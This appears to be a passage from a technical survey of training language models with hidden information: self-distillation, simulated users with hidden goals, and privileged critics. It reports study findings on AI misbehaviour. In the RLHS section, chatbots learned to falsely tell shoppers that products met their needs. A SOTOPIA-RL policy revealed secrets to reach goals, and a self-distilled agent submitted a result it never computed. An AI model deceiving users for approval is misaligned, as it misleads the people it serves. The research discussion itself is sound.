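The student can reduce only the second part, and it does best by matching the average teacher. The first part measures how much the teacher's choices depend on z. For a teacher that always writes the right reply to the cover letter, the first part is about 0.61 nats (0.88 bits), however large the student is.

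Some versions measure the KL in the other direction, from student to teacher. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* describes the target of self-distillation as the geometric mean of the teachers instead of the ordinary average. If the teacher gives the right reply a 95% probability for each user, the student writes the light edit 68% of the time with the ordinary average and 76% with the geometric mean. The expected rewards are about 0.57 and 0.61, both below the 0.7 for always writing the light edit.

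Feng and colleagues also construct problems in which an informed teacher always succeeds, but its average advice is identical to what the student already does. When each attempt is ten tokens long, the student would keep succeeding once in 512 tries. So a teacher's success alone doesn't guarantee that the student will learn anything.

Most of the experiments use maths, where the case for a gap is weaker because a capable enough student could find the solution unaided. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, acknowledge this and apply their version of the proof to what the student can't yet work out. To see where that matters, they stopped a 1.7B model partway through its attempts and had it continue with and without seeing the solution.

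| Original attempt | Reached the right answer with the solution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in failure | 77% | 37% |
| Ended in success | 99% | 95% |

The solution helped mostly on failed attempts, where the student was least able to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. About 70% of training still used attempts that never reached a correct answer. Self-distillation raised average scores on three maths competitions by 3.05 points for the 1.7B model, 1.98 for a 4B model and 0.14 for an 8B model. When Hossain and colleagues trained only on successful attempts and replaced the solution with another of the student's attempts, the gains were 3.64, 3.84 and 3.19.

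The fall to 0.14 probably exaggerates how badly the method does on larger models. In a longer run on four times as many problems, reported in the same paper, ordinary self-distillation raised the 8B model's score by about 2.2 points, to 64.8%. Most of the scores also come from a single training run.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that their student's accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while the student increasingly cited reference solutions it had never received (discussed in a later chapter). They explain the decline by splitting each update into two parts. One moves the student towards the average teacher, and the other towards whatever the particular solution favoured. The first part shrinks as the student approaches the average, but the second does not, so it eventually dominates. The second part should cancel out over many examples,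 but training uses one small batch at a time and doesn't reliably undo what earlier batches did.

### Confidence that the student can't justify

An informed teacher also writes less and expresses less doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how many times one model used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", in its answers to 100 maths problems. Without the solution, the model used these words 182.5 times per answer and scored 0.30. With the full solution in its prompt, it used them 8.8 times per answer, wrote about a seventh as much and scored 0.98.

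They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. The table shows its scores on two maths tests.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers written without help | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers written with the solution at hand | 20.2 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so errors in the data can't explain the drop. The answers written with help were also much shorter, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of showing less working. But both changes result from having the solution. A student that imitates this style commits to an approach early and checks it less, even though it doesn't have the solution.

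In the cover letter example, the equivalent would be a teacher that never writes "if you have more time, I'd restructure this", because it knows the deadline and its replies are better without that sentence. A policy that learned from this teacher would drop the sentence too, even though it doesn't know the deadline and the sentence made its reply useful both to users with more time and to users without it.

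### How much of the gain comes from the hidden information

Even when self-distillation works, the hidden solution may not be the reason. Qiu and Agarwal tested this in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) by training some students with teachers that saw only the problem. They used three sizes of Qwen3, a model that can be set to write out long reasoning before it answers. The largest lasting gains came when this setting was on for the teacher and off for the student.

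In that arrangement, students whose teachers lacked the solution scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points higher at the three sizes than students whose teachers had it, although the smallest difference could be chance. On problems the model had failed to solve in 12 attempts, seeing the solution raised the teachers' success rate from under 3% to between 41% and 64%. But when a teacher with the solution had to say whether a partial answer contained a mistake, it caught only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones.

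*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 ways of supplying hidden information on agent tasks, with three student models, and found a similar mismatch. How much the information helped the teacher did not reliably predict how much the student learned. Observations from the environment and advice about specific mistakes often worked better than a correct solution alone.

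What the policy can learn depends heavily on whether the hidden information changes from prompt to prompt. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that self-distillation failed on maths, where each problem has its own solution, but worked when the hidden text was a fixed system prompt or a rule about style. The formula predicts this. If z is the same for every prompt, the average teacher is the same as the teacher, and the student can learn everything the teacher does. OpenAI's safety specification is hidden context of this kind, whereas a user's deadline changes from user to user.

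*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) uses a related standard, ranking hidden information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution. This is sensible for maths, but it doesn't account for the deadline, which presupposes no particular edit and still can't be recovered from the prompt.

### Using what the teacher knows without copying it

One remedy is to give the student more of what the teacher sees. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) gives both a description of the user built up over earlier conversations. Only the teacher sees the user's next message, which may show whether the user liked the reply. The student can use the description to predict much of what the teacher would do.

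In other methods, the reward determines what the student learns. Weihs and colleagues had the student imitate the teacher only where a helper model, limited to the student's view, could predict the teacher's action, and trained the student on rewards everywhere else. On the cover letter, the student would copy how the teacher fixes a typo but learn from the score whether to edit or rewrite. Yang and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer to determine whether each token becomes more or less likely, and used the teacher only to set the size of the change. After training, their model's average score on five tests that combine text and images was 4.69 percentage points higher.

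*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the hidden information in the policy's prompt for part of training. When most attempts at a task fail, another model writes a short instruction for that task. The policy tries again with the instruction in its prompt and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. It gets no instruction at test time. The method relies on the policy being able to do most of a successful attempt without help. In 78% of the successful guided attempts examined, the instruction strongly influenced exactly one step.

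Their method beat ordinary GRPO by 7% to 58% in relative terms on tests of app use and software repair, while self-distillation could leave an agent worse than before training. In one case, a self-distilled agent copied the teacher's short, confident two-step routine but called the wrong service and submitted a result it had never computed. The teacher had been given an instruction saying which service to use. The student didn't have that instruction, so it could reproduce only the routine.

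## Training against simulated users with hidden goals

A policy can learn to ask about a deadline only if someone can answer during training. That is usually a simulated user, since real conversations are scarce and the people in them seldom write down what they wanted. The developer chooses the simulated user's goal in advance and can also give it to the grader.

### One round of training

The table follows the cover letter through one round and shows what each participant has at each step.

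| Step | Policy | Simulated user | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A program draws a profile and goal | Nothing, or the profile without the goal | Profile and goal | Profile and goal |
| 2. The user opens | "Please look at my cover letter" | Writes this message | Not yet involved |
| 3. The two talk for several turns | The messages so far | The messages, profile and goal | Not yet involved |
| 4. The grader scores the conversation | Nothing | No longer involved | All messages, profile and goal |
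| 5. The program updates the policy | Its own messages become more or less likely | No longer involved | No longer involved |

In step 5, the program compares the score with those of other conversations that began the same way.

*PB-GRPO*, from researchers at Amazon, follows this pattern and includes a full example profile. Yining Luo is a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a more successful cousin. She wants someone to listen without judging her or giving advice. Her profile also lists what makes her open up, such as acknowledging the pressure she is under, and what makes her withdraw, such as immediate advice or stories about successful designers.

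The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, reads her persona, her hidden preference, these lists and the conversation, and gives a score between 0 and 1 after every turn. Only the last score is used as the reward. The grader is instructed to consider earlier mistakes and recoveries, so a policy that begins with advice and then starts listening can still earn part of the reward.

The policy may be able to learn Yining's preference from its prompt. The researchers withhold only the preference and the lists of reactions, so the policy apparently still sees her scenario, which includes her wish for space to talk instead of more suggestions for improvement. A policy could therefore do well with her by reading its prompt, without inferring anything from her messages. A developer who wants to train a policy to infer goals from conversation should check every field it can read for hints about the goal.

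The method computes the shared standard deviation mentioned in the previous chapter across a bucket of four users who want the same thing but differ in manner and situation. If four conversations with Yining score 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72, ordinary GRPO divides each score's difference from their average by their own standard deviation, about 0.007. The best conversation then gets an advantage of 1.4 for a difference that is probably noise. If the standard deviation across the bucket is 0.1, its advantage is only 0.1. The method still subtracts the average of Yining's conversations alone, so the policy gets no credit for being assigned a user who is easy to please.

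This method had the highest success rate in the previous chapter's comparison, where success meant a score above 0.70. The paper does not report a success rate for the model before training, so the total benefit of training is unclear.

### How much the user gives away

A conversation helps the policy only if the user's messages contain clues to the goal. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the user gives fewer clues. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story and one of eight hidden intentions, such as wanting practical advice or wanting someone to listen.

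DeepSeek-V3 both plays the user and supplies the reward. After each reply from the policy, it works out what the reply was meant to convey and whether this fits the user's hidden intention. It then changes the user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points and writes the next message in a mood that matches the new score. The policy's reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

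Training on 500 scenarios raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on 100 test scenarios from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. On everyday chat, which was not part of the training, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, well below Gemini's 83.3. Its score on a maths test fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. But DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulated user in both training and testing, so part of the gain may not carry over to other simulated users.

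Wang and colleagues then trained policies with a more reserved user. The ordinary user may hint at its needs but should not state its intention, while the reserved one is strictly forbidden to reveal it. They tested each policy with both kinds of user. Some policies wrote out their reasoning before each message, and others replied directly.

| Training user | Policy | Test with ordinary users | Test with reserved users |
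|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reasons first | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | Replies directly | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Reserved | Reasons first | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Reserved | Replies directly | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with reserved users gave worse results even in tests with reserved users. Secrecy may not be the cause, because the reserved user was also harder to please. It reacted well to 33.1% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary user. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users give a weak policy too little positive feedback to learn from.

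Secrecy could still matter by itself. In the cover letter example from the previous chapter, a light edit without asking earned 0.7 on average, and asking first and then writing the right reply earned 0.9. Suppose the user answers the question only with probability d. When no answer comes, the policy falls back on the light edit and earns 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Asking is then worth

0.9d + 0.6(1 − d)

This is more than 0.7 only if d is above one third. The policy learns to ask if simulated users always answer, and to guess if they hardly ever do. It will therefore learn the right habit for real users only if the simulated ones answer about as often as real ones do.

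The policy can also get clues from a record of the user's past instead of from a conversation. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, the policy searches a user's earlier questions while it works on a new one. In one example, a user asks how many papers a postdoc should expect to publish. The policy searches for the user's field and institution, finds an earlier question about jobs for people with a doctorate in mathematics, and infers that the user's field is mathematics.

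In PR², the grader sees the user's own account of what they wanted from this particular answer, which the policy can't search. It scores the answer on a list of aspects that matter to the user. With Qwen2.5-7B, PR² averaged 0.526 out of 1, compared with 0.469 for the best competing method and 0.378 without any user information. Across three models, it beat the best competitor by 8.8% to 12% in relative terms.

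The researchers also had a model answer each question without the user's history, and subtracted that answer's score when calculating advantages. Leaving out this step lowered the 7B model's result from 0.526 to 0.474, with similar drops for the other two models. They say the comparison teaches the policy to search the history only when this helps.

The printed formula does not support that explanation, because it subtracts the same amount from every answer in the group, in addition to the group's average. If two answers score 0.6 and 0.4 and the answer without history scores 0.3, they get 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.2 and 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.4 before division by the standard deviation. The gap between them is still 0.2. Both answers become less likely, but this effect cancels out over many samples because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. The improvement may have come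 from a change in the noise or size of the updates, or from code that differs from the formula.

### Labels written after the conversation

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which message earned it. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) address this by scoring each message after the conversation ends. Two agents talk, each with a private goal. In one conversation, Donovan wants to persuade his friend Noah to watch a comedy, and offers to buy him a bubble tea. The policy plays one of the agents and is rewarded for reaching its own goal, so the setup tests social skill more than helpfulness to a user.

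GPT-4o first plays both agents. After each conversation, it rates how fully an agent reached its goal, then how much each of that agent's messages contributed. A message's label is the product of the two scores. If Donovan's success scores 9 and the offer of tea gets the full mark of 1, the offer's label is 9, while small talk with a mark of 0.2 gets 1.8. The researchers produce similar labels for improving the relationship and gaining knowledge, then put all three kinds on a common scale and average them.

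The labelling prompt contains the chosen agent's goal and background and the whole conversation, but not the partner's goal. GPT-4o therefore has access to what Noah wanted only if he revealed it in a message. Its main advantage over the policy is that its prompt includes Noah's later replies. The people who later evaluated the trained policies did see both agents' goals.

Yu and colleagues then fit a reward model to the labels by least squares. Its input is only the conversation up to the message it scores, so it learns the average label for similar messages at similar points in a conversation. It scores an offer of tea by how well similar offers worked in GPT-4o's conversations, regardless of what this particular Noah thinks of it.

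To test whether hindsight helped, the researchers also trained a reward model on labels that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the rest of the conversation. On the 14 hardest scenarios, the policy trained with hindsight labels scored 7.81 out of 10 for reaching its goal, and the one trained without hindsight scored 6.69. A policy that only imitated GPT-4o, without reinforcement learning, scored 6.76. Both reward models had the same inputs when they scored messages, so the improvement came from better labels. Hidden information can therefore help even if the reward model never sees it.

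The policy's score also depended on how credit was divided among messages. When every message received the full score of its conversation, the policy scored only 5.61, worse than imitation. Scoring each message separately, still based only on the goal, raised this to 7.21.

GPT-4o supplied both the labels and these test scores, so human ratings are an important check. People rated 28 conversations for each policy.

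| Policy | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier method, SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People ranked the policies in the same order, but the benefit of the two extra rewards shrank from 0.60 to 0.09. They did not rate the policy trained without hindsight, so the paper's clearest result depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

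The training also had side effects. Compared with imitation, the average message grew from 37 to 77 words. On the full set of 90 scenarios, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61, where 0 is perfect and −10 is worst. The reward did not cover secrets, so the policy was not penalized for revealing one to reach its goal.

### Goals and momentary satisfaction

Suppose the policy tells an applicant that their cover letter has a dull opening and omits a skill listed in the job advert, and the applicant is disappointed. A grader given only the applicant's mood will favor a reply that praises the letter. If the grader is told that the applicant wants to be hired, it can score the criticism higher, because the criticism identifies two faults that the applicant can fix.

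How much this helps depends on what kind of goal the developer writes down. In Wang and colleagues' training set, 66 of the 500 users want a critical analysis of what went wrong, and another 66 want to hear that they were not at fault. A grader that is given the goal can reward criticism for the first group and agreement for the second, which it could not do with only a general idea of pleasant conversation. But a user who did behave badly can still leave with a high emotion score after hearing that they did nothing wrong, because the goal describes what the user wants to hear and the score does not reflect what happens to them afterwards.

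Half of the 500 simulated users want self-reflection, analysis or advice, but the trained policies seldom gave advice or analysed the problem, and relied increasingly on praise and empathy. Wang and colleagues see this as progress towards genuine empathy. The policies may instead have learned a manner that pleases most simulated users, whatever they came for. However, the best policy's advice lowered users' scores at the start of training and raised them by the end, which supports Wang and colleagues' view.

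*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the judgment. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing between three products. The chatbot has a table of every product's features, and the shopper has to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B plays the shopper, decides what to buy and judges which of two conversations was better. In one version it judges straight after the conversation, and in the other it first learns how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television really has the 8K resolution the shopper needed.

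When the judgment was immediate, chatbots learned to falsely claim that products met the shopper's needs. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Real value, or utility, was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

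| The chatbot learned from judgments made | Rating straight away (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Their first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate judgments did not correlate significantly with utility. This is strong evidence against using satisfaction at the end of a conversation as a substitute for the user's goal, at least where the policy knows facts that the user can't check. But the setting was artificial, because the researchers gave participants their requirements and showed them replies that the chatbots had written in advance.

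Liang and colleagues explain the result by noting that a shopper's immediate judgment depends on their beliefs, which the chatbot can change with a false statement, while the outcome depends on the product. They argue that even an imperfect simulation of the outcome removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the model that produces it doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. A policy could still exploit the simulation's consistent mistakes. If the model wrongly predicted that everyone is happy with the largest television, the chatbot would learn to recommend it.

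Learning from hindsight was also easier here than it would be with a cover letter. The chatbot already had the table of features, so judgments made after the outcome rewarded it for reporting what was in the table. For a cover letter, the outcome would be whether the applicant got an interview, which also depends on the employer and the other applicants. A developer would therefore need many outcomes to find out which kind of reply helps.

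### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

The main objection to all this training is that a simulated user can follow its profile perfectly and still behave unlike any real person. When the policy asks about the deadline, a simulated applicant may reply in a polite, complete sentence, while a real applicant in a hurry might ignore the question and paste the letter again. A policy trained on the simulated replies would overestimate the benefit of asking.

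*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,000 sessions between people and AI agents, half of them from one company's internal assistant. Users sent more than one message in 75.9% of the sessions, and they corrected the agent in 38.7% of these multi-message sessions. The most common complaint was that the agent had lost track of the context. Many sessions involved coding or data analysis, so the rates may differ for other kinds of help.

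Language models that play users tend to write long, cooperative messages, and sometimes they stop playing the user and start doing the task themselves. Lv and colleagues gave their simulated users a hidden profile and a set of memories, and told them to keep messages short, ask one thing at a time and check the agent's results. They also flagged any message longer than 1,500 characters as a sign that the model may have stopped playing the user, since 99.2% of real follow-up messages are shorter.

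They then fine-tuned two models to imitate 6,300 of the resulting conversations, without using a reward. Overall scores rose by 4.1% for one model and 15.7% for the other on a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. Because the user was simulated, the test can't show how much of this improvement carries over to people.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They trained simulated users on about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, consisting of a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a note on whether the reply deserves criticism or praise. The real users left no such assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations.

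The researchers compared the ratings with those real people gave in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. The table shows rank correlations. The prompted users are ordinary chat models instructed to act as a user.

| Model size | Prompted user, all | Trained user, all | Prompted user, documents | Trained user, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.073 | 0.273 |
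| 12B | 0.295 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.330 |
| 27B | 0.343 | 0.383 | 0.225 | 0.342 |

Training helped, although the overall gain at the largest size was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from document writing, the task closest to the cover letter. On maths at the largest size, the trained user did slightly worse than the prompted one (0.390 against 0.421).

Even the best overall figure, 0.401, is far from a close match. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a simulated user at that level orders two random conversations the same way as the human ratings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best achievable figure is below 100%, because a second person wouldn't match the ratings perfectly either. Training can average out random errors in a simulated user's ratings, but it will reinforce any consistent difference from real people.

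Giving the simulated user a description of what the person wanted from the conversation made its criticisms match those of real users more closely. For the 12B model, the F1 score for this match rose from 64.8 to 73.0 out of 100. However, Gemini wrote the descriptions from the real conversations, so they may contain hints about what the person went on to say.

Naous and colleagues also used their simulated users to train a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They tested it on tasks with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements each. Before training, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements.

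| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | The simulated user's own ratings | 40.5% |
| Trained, with private assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Trained, with private assessments | The simulated user's own ratings | 41.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training with any simulated user, and making that user more realistic added about one percentage point. Using the simulated user's own ratings cut the computation by more than half, because no separate judge had to read the conversations. But the test grades a single reply to each task, so it provides little evidence of whether the assistant learned to find out what a user wants over several turns.

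Developers can check that ability more directly by measuring the behaviour their reward depends on. For the cover letter, they could count how often real applicants answer a question about the deadline and adjust the simulated applicants to match. If only a quarter of real applicants answer, a policy that has learned to ask every time will do worse with them than one that makes the light edit.

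## Giving the hidden information to a critic

Suppose the policy asks an applicant about the deadline, learns that the letter must go out today, and makes a light edit that scores 0.9. To divide the credit between the question and the edit, a critic estimates the final score before each message. If the estimate is 0.6 before the question and 0.9 before the edit, the question gets an advantage of +0.3 and the edit gets 0.

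A grader and a critic can receive the same user profile, but their mistakes affect training differently. The grader's score defines what training rewards, so if the grader interprets the profile incorrectly, the policy learns to produce answers the user doesn't want. The critic only predicts that score. If developers use the prediction purely as a baseline, a number subtracted from the final score, its errors can make training noisier but don't change which answers training favours on average.

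### Why a baseline drops out of the average

Write h for everything the policy has seen so far, a for its next action (a token or a whole message), R for the final score and b(h, z) for the critic's estimate. Training moves the policy in the direction of the policy gradient, which is the average of

(R − b(h, z)) · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction that makes action a more likely. For a given h and z, the baseline contributes (apart from its minus sign)

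Σ_a π(a | h) · b(h, z) · ∇ log π(a | h) = b(h, z) · Σ_a ∇π(a | h) = b(h, z) · ∇1 = 0

The estimate b(h, z) moves outside the sum because it doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The argument works for any b, however much information the critic receives.

In this example, two equally common types of user, lenient and demanding, both slightly prefer a light edit to a rewrite. The policy is the simplest kind, with one adjustable number, and currently writes each reply half the time, so ∇ log π is +0.5 for the light edit and −0.5 for the rewrite. The last three columns show this value multiplied by (score − baseline), so a positive number makes light edits more likely.

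| User and reply | Score | No baseline | Critic without z | Critic with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, light edit | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.175 | +0.05 |
| Lenient, rewrite | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.075 | +0.05 |
| Demanding, light edit | 0.4 | +0.20 | −0.075 | +0.05 |
| Demanding, rewrite | 0.2 | −0.10 | +0.175 | +0.05 |
| Average | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The critic without z subtracts 0.55 from every score, while the critic with z subtracts 0.8 for lenient users and 0.3 for demanding ones. All three columns have the same average, but only the critic with z moves the policy in the right direction on every update. Scoring a group of answers for the same user has a similar effect, but it requires several answers per user, while the critic needs only one.

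Giving the critic the hidden information doesn't always make the updates less noisy, even though, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out, an ideal critic predicts at least as well with more information. In the original cover letter example, users in a hurry want light edits and the others want rewrites. Suppose the policy already makes light edits 80% of the time. A perfect critic that knows the deadline expects a score of 0.8 for users in a hurry and 0.2 for the others, while one that doesn't know it expects 0.62 for everyone. Knowing the deadline cuts the average squared prediction error from 0.24 to 0.16 but nearly doubles the variance of the updates. The increase comes from the rare rewrites. Each one moves the policy four times as far as a light edit with the same advantage, and the informed critic's estimate is off by 0.8 on every rewrite.

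### What the critic may see

For the baseline to drop out, z must not reveal anything about the next action that h doesn't already reveal. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore let the critic use a fixed reference answer, or other attempts at the same prompt with their scores. They exclude anything the current attempt produces later, including the remaining tokens, the reward and any feedback. If the critic were given the final score, it could predict that score perfectly, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

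A deadline is safe to give the critic because the developer sets it before the policy writes anything. The user's reply to a question is safe to give when the critic judges the messages that follow, but not when it judges the question itself.

Many training methods also use the critic for more than a baseline. They replace part of the final score with the critic's own later estimates, which is called bootstrapping. In the one-step version, the advantage of an action is

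r + V(h′, z′) − V(h, z)

where V is the critic's estimate, r is any reward received at this step, and h′ and z′ describe the situation after the action. The last term is still a baseline. But V(h′, z′) depends on the action, so its errors don't cancel and can change what the policy learns.

Robotics researchers often gave the critic only the simulator's hidden state s. In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato show why this can go wrong. The state determines how the environment will behave, but the policy acts on its history, and the same state can follow very different histories.

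Suppose the critic's input includes the fact that an applicant has weeks until the deadline, but not the conversation. A policy that has asked about the deadline will do the rewrite and get a reward of 0.9, while one that hasn't will make a light edit and get 0. If the policy asks half the time, the critic's estimate is 0.45 whether or not the policy has asked, so with one-step bootstrapping the question gets no credit. If the critic's input also includes the conversation, its estimate rises from 0.45 to 0.9 after the question, which gives the question an advantage of +0.45.

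The proof has the same structure. It considers two histories that imply the same beliefs about the state but lead the policy to act differently. Their true values generally differ, but a critic given only the state must assign both the same average value, so it is wrong about at least one. A second problem is that, without a time step, there is generally no single correct value for the critic to learn, because the value of a state depends on which histories led to it, and these can have any length.

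Both problems disappear if the critic sees the history and the state together, because V(h, s), averaged over the states possible given h, equals V(h). Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. Only the agent with the combined critic learned to solve the two tasks that required visiting a priest to find out which exit led to heaven and which to hell. Agents whose critic saw only the state did well on one task. On the other seven, they failed, settled for a poor strategy or collapsed partway through training.

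### Choosing what to show

The full state of a language model's user is seldom available, but Ebi and colleagues prove that the critic doesn't need it. If the critic sees the history and its values are correct, it can also use any signal that depends on the current state without biasing the policy gradient. The signal could be a deadline, a partial profile or even the action an informed expert would take. The expert's action only helps the critic predict the score, so the policy avoids the imitation gap.

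An allowed signal may still be useless. In one artificial environment, the state had five features. The policy could see the first two, but the reward depended almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. The researchers measured total reward during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Features shown to the critic | Total reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| No extra signal | 106 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 108 |
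| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 123 |
| All five | 119 |

Results within each row varied by 16,000 to 18,000, so the small gap between the last two rows could easily be chance. The table is therefore better evidence for giving the critic relevant information than for leaving out irrelevant information. But in another experiment, a critic with the full state struggled on a memory game, probably because most of that state was irrelevant.

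Ebi and colleagues suggest two checks. Before training the policy, a developer can test whether the signal is related to the part of the final score that the history and action don't explain. They can also train one critic with the signal and one without it, then compare their errors on new episodes. For the cover letter, the deadline should pass both checks and the user's favourite sport should fail them.

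There are two explanations for why an extra signal helps. Ebi and colleagues emphasize that scores vary less once the critic knows more about the situation. Baisero and Amato suspect that the state is a convenient summary of the history, and that any state drawn at random from those the history allows would work as well as the true one. The table of lenient and demanding users doesn't fit this second explanation, because a randomly drawn user type would be wrong half the time and would make those updates noisier than giving the critic no type. The second explanation does fit maths, where the answer follows from the problem and giving it to the critic only saves the work of deriving it.

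### Solved grids and other attempts

Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea on a 4B language model, using the critic only as a baseline. The critic estimated the final score at every token, and training subtracted this estimate from the actual score. They compared a critic that saw the hidden information, an ordinary critic, and the group average that GRPO uses.

| Task | Extra information for the critic | Ordinary critic compared with the group average |
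|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles, 1 attempt per prompt | Correct answer | No group to compare with |
| Reasoning puzzles, 8 attempts | Correct answer | Better |
| Predicting a program's input or output, 4 attempts | The other three attempts and their scores | Slightly worse |
| Sudoku, 4 attempts | Solved grid | Worse |

The informed critic gave the best result in all four settings. Its lead over the ordinary critic was smallest on the reasoning puzzles with eight attempts and largest on Sudoku. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the remaining cells can still be filled correctly, which means solving much of the puzzle, while the informed critic only has to compare the grid with the solution.

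The program task shows that the critic can benefit from hidden information even if the developer has no answer key. The other attempts already exist, and the critic can use them to judge how hard the prompt is and which approaches succeed.

These results are averages of only two or three training runs. They measure reward on the training tasks, so they don't show how well the policies handle new ones. Training with a critic also took extra hardware, which on Sudoku meant six eight-GPU machines, compared with four for the group average. The two critics had the same resources, so the comparison between them is fairer.

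Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a safeguard for poor critics, called TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

(1 − ρ) · average score of the other attempts + ρ · critic's estimate

Training starts with ρ at 0 and raises it as the critic's predictions improve. Each batch uses a value of ρ fitted to earlier batches, because fitting it to the batch's own scores would break the condition on what the baseline may depend on. With an ordinary critic, the mixture beat the critic alone on all four tasks tested. The mixture also beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

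Unlike the teacher in self-distillation, a baseline can't use comments on the finished attempt. But the critic never provides answers for the policy to imitate, so the developer doesn't have to worry that the policy will copy reasoning it can't justify.

### Faster training and an earlier peak

A policy's reward on its training tasks can keep rising after it has stopped getting better at new ones. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found signs of this in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* when they gave reference answers to the critic. They trained a 1.5B model on just 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, and tested it on AIME 2025, a maths competition.

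With the reference answers, the critic predicted scores better and the policy's training reward rose faster. The policy's AIME score also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined. The policy never saw the answers, so it can't have copied them from its prompt.

A likely explanation is overfitting. The run had 1,500 rounds of 1,024 attempts, or roughly 1,050 attempts per problem. Training rewards the policy only for its score on those 1,460 problems. A more accurate critic helps the policy raise that score sooner, so the policy can also pick up habits that work only on these problems sooner. The baseline argument does not rule out overfitting, because it guarantees only that the critic leaves the training goal unchanged.

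The baseline argument also doesn't fully apply to this experiment, because the critic did more than supply a baseline. A setting called λ controls the balance between the final score and the critic's later estimates in the advantage. At λ = 1, the advantage uses only the final score, with the critic as a baseline. Qi and colleagues used 0.99 for the policy, which reduces the weight of the final score by 1% for every token between the action and the end of the answer. A thousand tokens before the end, that weight is about 0.00004, so the policy learns almost entirely from the critic's estimates.

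In their next experiment, which used no reference answers, AIME scores also peaked and then fell when λ was 0.99. With λ = 1, training was slower but the scores did not fall after peaking. The reference answers may therefore have sped up a decline that λ = 0.99 was already causing. Qi and colleagues chose a compromise that adjusts λ to the length of each response, so that the final score keeps about 8% of its weight at the first token.

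A little bootstrapping can still help. Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments, but in a side experiment, lowering λ to about 0.99989 raised the training reward with both the ordinary and the informed critic. At that value, the final score keeps about 40% of its weight at the start of an 8,192-token answer.

On a larger set of 40,300 problems, showing the critic the reference answers sped up training and raised AIME scores. Full official solutions also helped a little, although they existed for only about 7,300 of the problems. These gains support the overfitting explanation, but λ also differed between the two studies, so the amount of data may not fully explain the different results. A developer with few training problems should watch the score on held-out problems and stop training when it peaks, which may happen earlier with an informed critic.

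Qi and colleagues also tried open-ended requests, where a judge scored each answer against a marking guideline written for that request. Showing the critic the same guideline improved its predictions but not the policy. They suggest the task may have been too easy for the extra accuracy to matter.

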